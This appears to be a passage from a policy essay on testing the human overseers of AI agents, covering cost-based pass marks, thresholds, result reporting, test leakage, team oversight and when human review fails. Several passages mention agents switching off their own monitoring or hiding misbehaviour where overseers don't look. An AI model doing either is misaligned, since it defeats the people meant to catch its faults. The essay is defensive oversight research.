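A pass mark for seeded faults should depend on the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an AI agent approves small loans, and 2% of its decisions contain a serious error. An error that gets through costs £400 on average. When an overseer rejects a sound decision, a colleague has to look at it again, which costs £10. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the overseer's mistakes cost this much for every 1,000 decisions:

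20 × (1 − H) × £400 + 980 × F × £10 = £8,000 × (1 − H) + £9,800 × F

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | £8,000 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | £9,800 |
| Matches the experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | £5,460 |
| Catches many faults, with few false alarms | 80% | 10% | £2,580 |
| Catches more faults, with many false alarms | 90% | 30% | £3,740 |

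If the lender can accept mistakes costing up to £3,000, an overseer with a false-alarm rate of 10% has to catch at least 75% of faults, and one with a rate of 20% has to catch at least 87%. If the lender based its pass mark only on the share of faults caught, the overseer who catches 90% would rank above the one who catches 80%, even though the higher-ranked overseer's mistakes cost £1,160 more.

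The same figures show how cautious an overseer should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes how to calculate the best threshold from the values and costs of each outcome. If correct decisions count as zero, the calculation is:

threshold = (share of sound cases × cost of a false alarm) / (share of faulty cases × cost of a miss)

For the loans, this threshold is (0.98 × £10) / (0.02 × £400), or about 1.2. The overseer should reject a decision when the evidence is at least 1.2 times as likely in a faulty decision as in a sound one. Even with this threshold, overseers who told faulty decisions from sound ones only as well as *EduPanel*'s experts would make errors costing about £5,000. Telling them to be stricter would save little, so they would need training or better tools.

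A laboratory that cannot put a price on a missed fault, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring, can instead decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss. If it doesn't set this figure, each monitor has to guess it. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains such a fault. If the laboratory would accept 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is about 10, and a monitor should wait for fairly strong evidence before stopping a run. If it would accept 100,000, the threshold is 0.1, and the monitor should stop a run on slight suspicion.

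Test results are uncertain, so a score near the limit shouldn't decide whether an overseer passes. An overseer who catches 24 of 30 faults and rejects six of 60 sound loans has an estimated cost of £2,580, but her true cost could be from about £1,200 to £3,900. Until she has more test results, a colleague should recheck a sample of her decisions. Someone who catches 29 faults and rejects three sound loans has an estimated cost of about £760 and would clearly pass.

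Faults that could do exceptional harm need a separate pass mark. For questions and probes, the 80% pass mark from the NRC's exam is a reasonable starting point, but everyone should have to correctly answer every question about how to stop the system.

### What to report

A report on an overseer should give hits, false alarms and calibration bias, each with the number of items and a 95% interval. It should also name the version of the AI system and list any kind of fault the overseer repeatedly missed. For example:

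| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults caught | 24 of 30 (80%) | 63% to 91% |
| Sound cases rejected | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5% to 20% |
| Probes answered correctly | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56% to 86% |
| Calibration bias on probes (mean confidence 85%) | +0.12 | −0.01 to +0.29 |

The last row shows that this overseer may not be overconfident. But if ten colleagues have similar results, the team as a whole is probably overconfident.

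The EDPS also suggests tracking how often overseers override the system. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because an overseer who overrides 2% of decisions may have caught every fault or rejected only sound decisions.

### What self-ratings may be used for

Employers may use self-ratings to track one person over time, because programmers tended to rate themselves as more thorough on tasks where they had spent longer than usual. They may also use them to ask about workload, such as whether a shift is too long. And they may treat a low rating as a request for help and send the case to a colleague. Low ratings shouldn't count against anyone, or people will stop giving them. Employers still need other checks, because overseers won't ask for help with faults they haven't noticed.

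Employers should not use self-ratings to certify competence or compare people, since programmers who rated themselves as more thorough didn't check for longer than others. They also shouldn't use self-ratings to judge which interface helps people understand an AI system better, because in the study of meal photographs, self-ratings didn't show which explanation helped people catch the AI's errors. Ratings can still show which interface people like or find more tiring.

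### Which clauses lack direct evidence

Most of this evidence comes from other jobs or from short experiments, and several clauses are reasoned guesses:

- No study has shown that a system knowledge test predicts who will catch an AI agent's faults at work.
- Evidence for probes comes mainly from simulators, and nobody has validated them on replayed agent runs.
- Confidence ratings reveal overconfidence, but no study has shown that collecting them improves oversight.
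- The retest intervals, the one-in-ten rule for model changes and the choice of three levels are matters of judgement.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) also treat how often to test as an open question, including whether to test again after updates or changes of staff. To help settle it, a company with 200 overseers could retest half of them every three months and the other half every six months, then compare how many seeded faults each group catches. It could also check whether test scores predict who finds the real faults that come to light later.

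### Cost, leaks and coaching

Employers might find this testing too expensive. Langer and colleagues compare it with a checklist, which is cheap but may show only that someone received training. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that an overseer would know when to press it. Testing people shows whether they catch faults, but experts must design the studies, and the results may not apply to another job. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when a checklist gives no clear answer.

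The test takes a modest amount of time for high-risk work. Suppose each question takes a minute, each replayed run 15 minutes and each seeded fault 10 minutes. An overseer at the middle level would spend about 11 hours a year on the test, since the sound cases can come from her ordinary work. Laboratory staff, who get 15 minutes for each fault, would spend about 40 hours. Retesting after model changes and writing the test items would take more time. Suppliers could reduce this work by giving deployers recorded runs and known errors. If the burden of testing would still outweigh the harm from the mistakes it could prevent, the employer should test less.

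Overseers may share test items with colleagues or learn to recognise old ones. Testers can slow this by changing names, dates and amounts, giving people different items in different weeks, and retiring items after a few uses. They should also compare scores on new and old items of similar difficulty. If a team catches 90% of the faults in old items but 60% in new ones, the higher figure probably reflects memory. Employers should encourage training in how the agent tends to fail, but teaching people the answers to particular items defeats the test.

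Laboratories should also store the results where their own AI models can't read them, and keep the results out of training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its misbehaviour there. A list of the faults that people usually miss would help an agent do this.

### Protecting the people who take the test

Planted faults are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If pay depends on the score, overseers will have a reason to look for test items instead of real faults. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

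Employers should tell staff that they plant faults, but not when. Individual results should go to the overseer and to whoever runs the training, and they should affect only training and oversight duties. The overseer should be able to challenge the answer key, since testers make mistakes. Employers have no good reason to track eye movements or heart rate, because neither reliably distinguished success from failure in the silent-defect experiment.

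These rules can't remove the conflict completely, because losing the right to work alone affects someone's job. But the consequences can be mild. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed faults with a break, a change of task or retraining. The EDPS checklist calls for "systemic reviews, not scapegoating" after failures, and for overseers to have the power to halt a system without fear of reprisal.

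### Understanding that is spread over a team

A team may understand a system that no single member fully understands. Gaube and colleagues describe layered oversight, in which some people check individual outputs, others look for trends, and others enforce the rules. The employer should test each person on their own role and check that at least two people on every shift can answer each critical question.

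The oversight team also needs to be tested as a whole. Testers can insert a fault at the start of the process and record whether anyone stops it before it would do harm, who stops it, and whether the warning reaches someone who can act. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Inserted faults can reveal this problem. If two people each catch 80% of faults alone and their mistakes are independent, together they should catch about 29 of 30 faults. If they catch only 25, they probably miss the same kinds of fault or rely on each other to check.

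A good team score doesn't show that any member can work alone, so anyone who covers a night shift without colleagues still has to pass individually.

### Systems that no reviewer can follow

Some AI systems may be too fast or complex for anyone to supervise well. The European Data Protection Supervisor quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that a person has "an impossible task" if they must check, in real time, a computer that does the job better than they do. A strict test for overseers of such a system could fail everyone and leave the employer with nobody to supervise it.

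If most trained staff score badly, the result is useful because it would show that human review isn't working as a safeguard. The likely cause is the system's design or the decision to deploy it. If nine in ten trained overseers normally pass, six failures in a group of ten would happen by chance in only about one of every 7,000 groups. Replacements for those six people would probably fail too.

When oversight staff fail a test, the employer first has to rule out a bad test or bad training by giving the same items to the people who know the system best. If these experts pass, the staff's training needs work. If they pass only with unlimited time, the caseload is too high or the agent is too fast. If they fail even with unlimited time, the display may hide the evidence, or the task may be beyond what people can do.

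Comparing how staff perform on a quiet test and in their ordinary work can reveal pressure from managers. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, the EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Such employees might do well on a test but miss the same errors at work, and more training wouldn't help them.

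Employers can't assume that experts will make up for a weak system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

Under the proposed standard, if fewer than half of trained overseers reach the pass mark for a kind of fault, the employer records no individual failures and stops counting human review as protection against that fault. The employer must then give the agent fewer permissions, slow it down, add automated checks or withdraw it. Gaube and colleagues similarly suggest that systems with many interacting agents may need limits built in before deployment, because overseeing them in real time may not be feasible.

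A laboratory might use another AI model to monitor an agent that people can't follow. Its staff would then supervise the monitor, and the laboratory would need to give them a new test that includes faults the monitor misses and false alarms it raises. If they can't tell when the monitor is wrong either, the laboratory shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard when it decides whether to release the agent.
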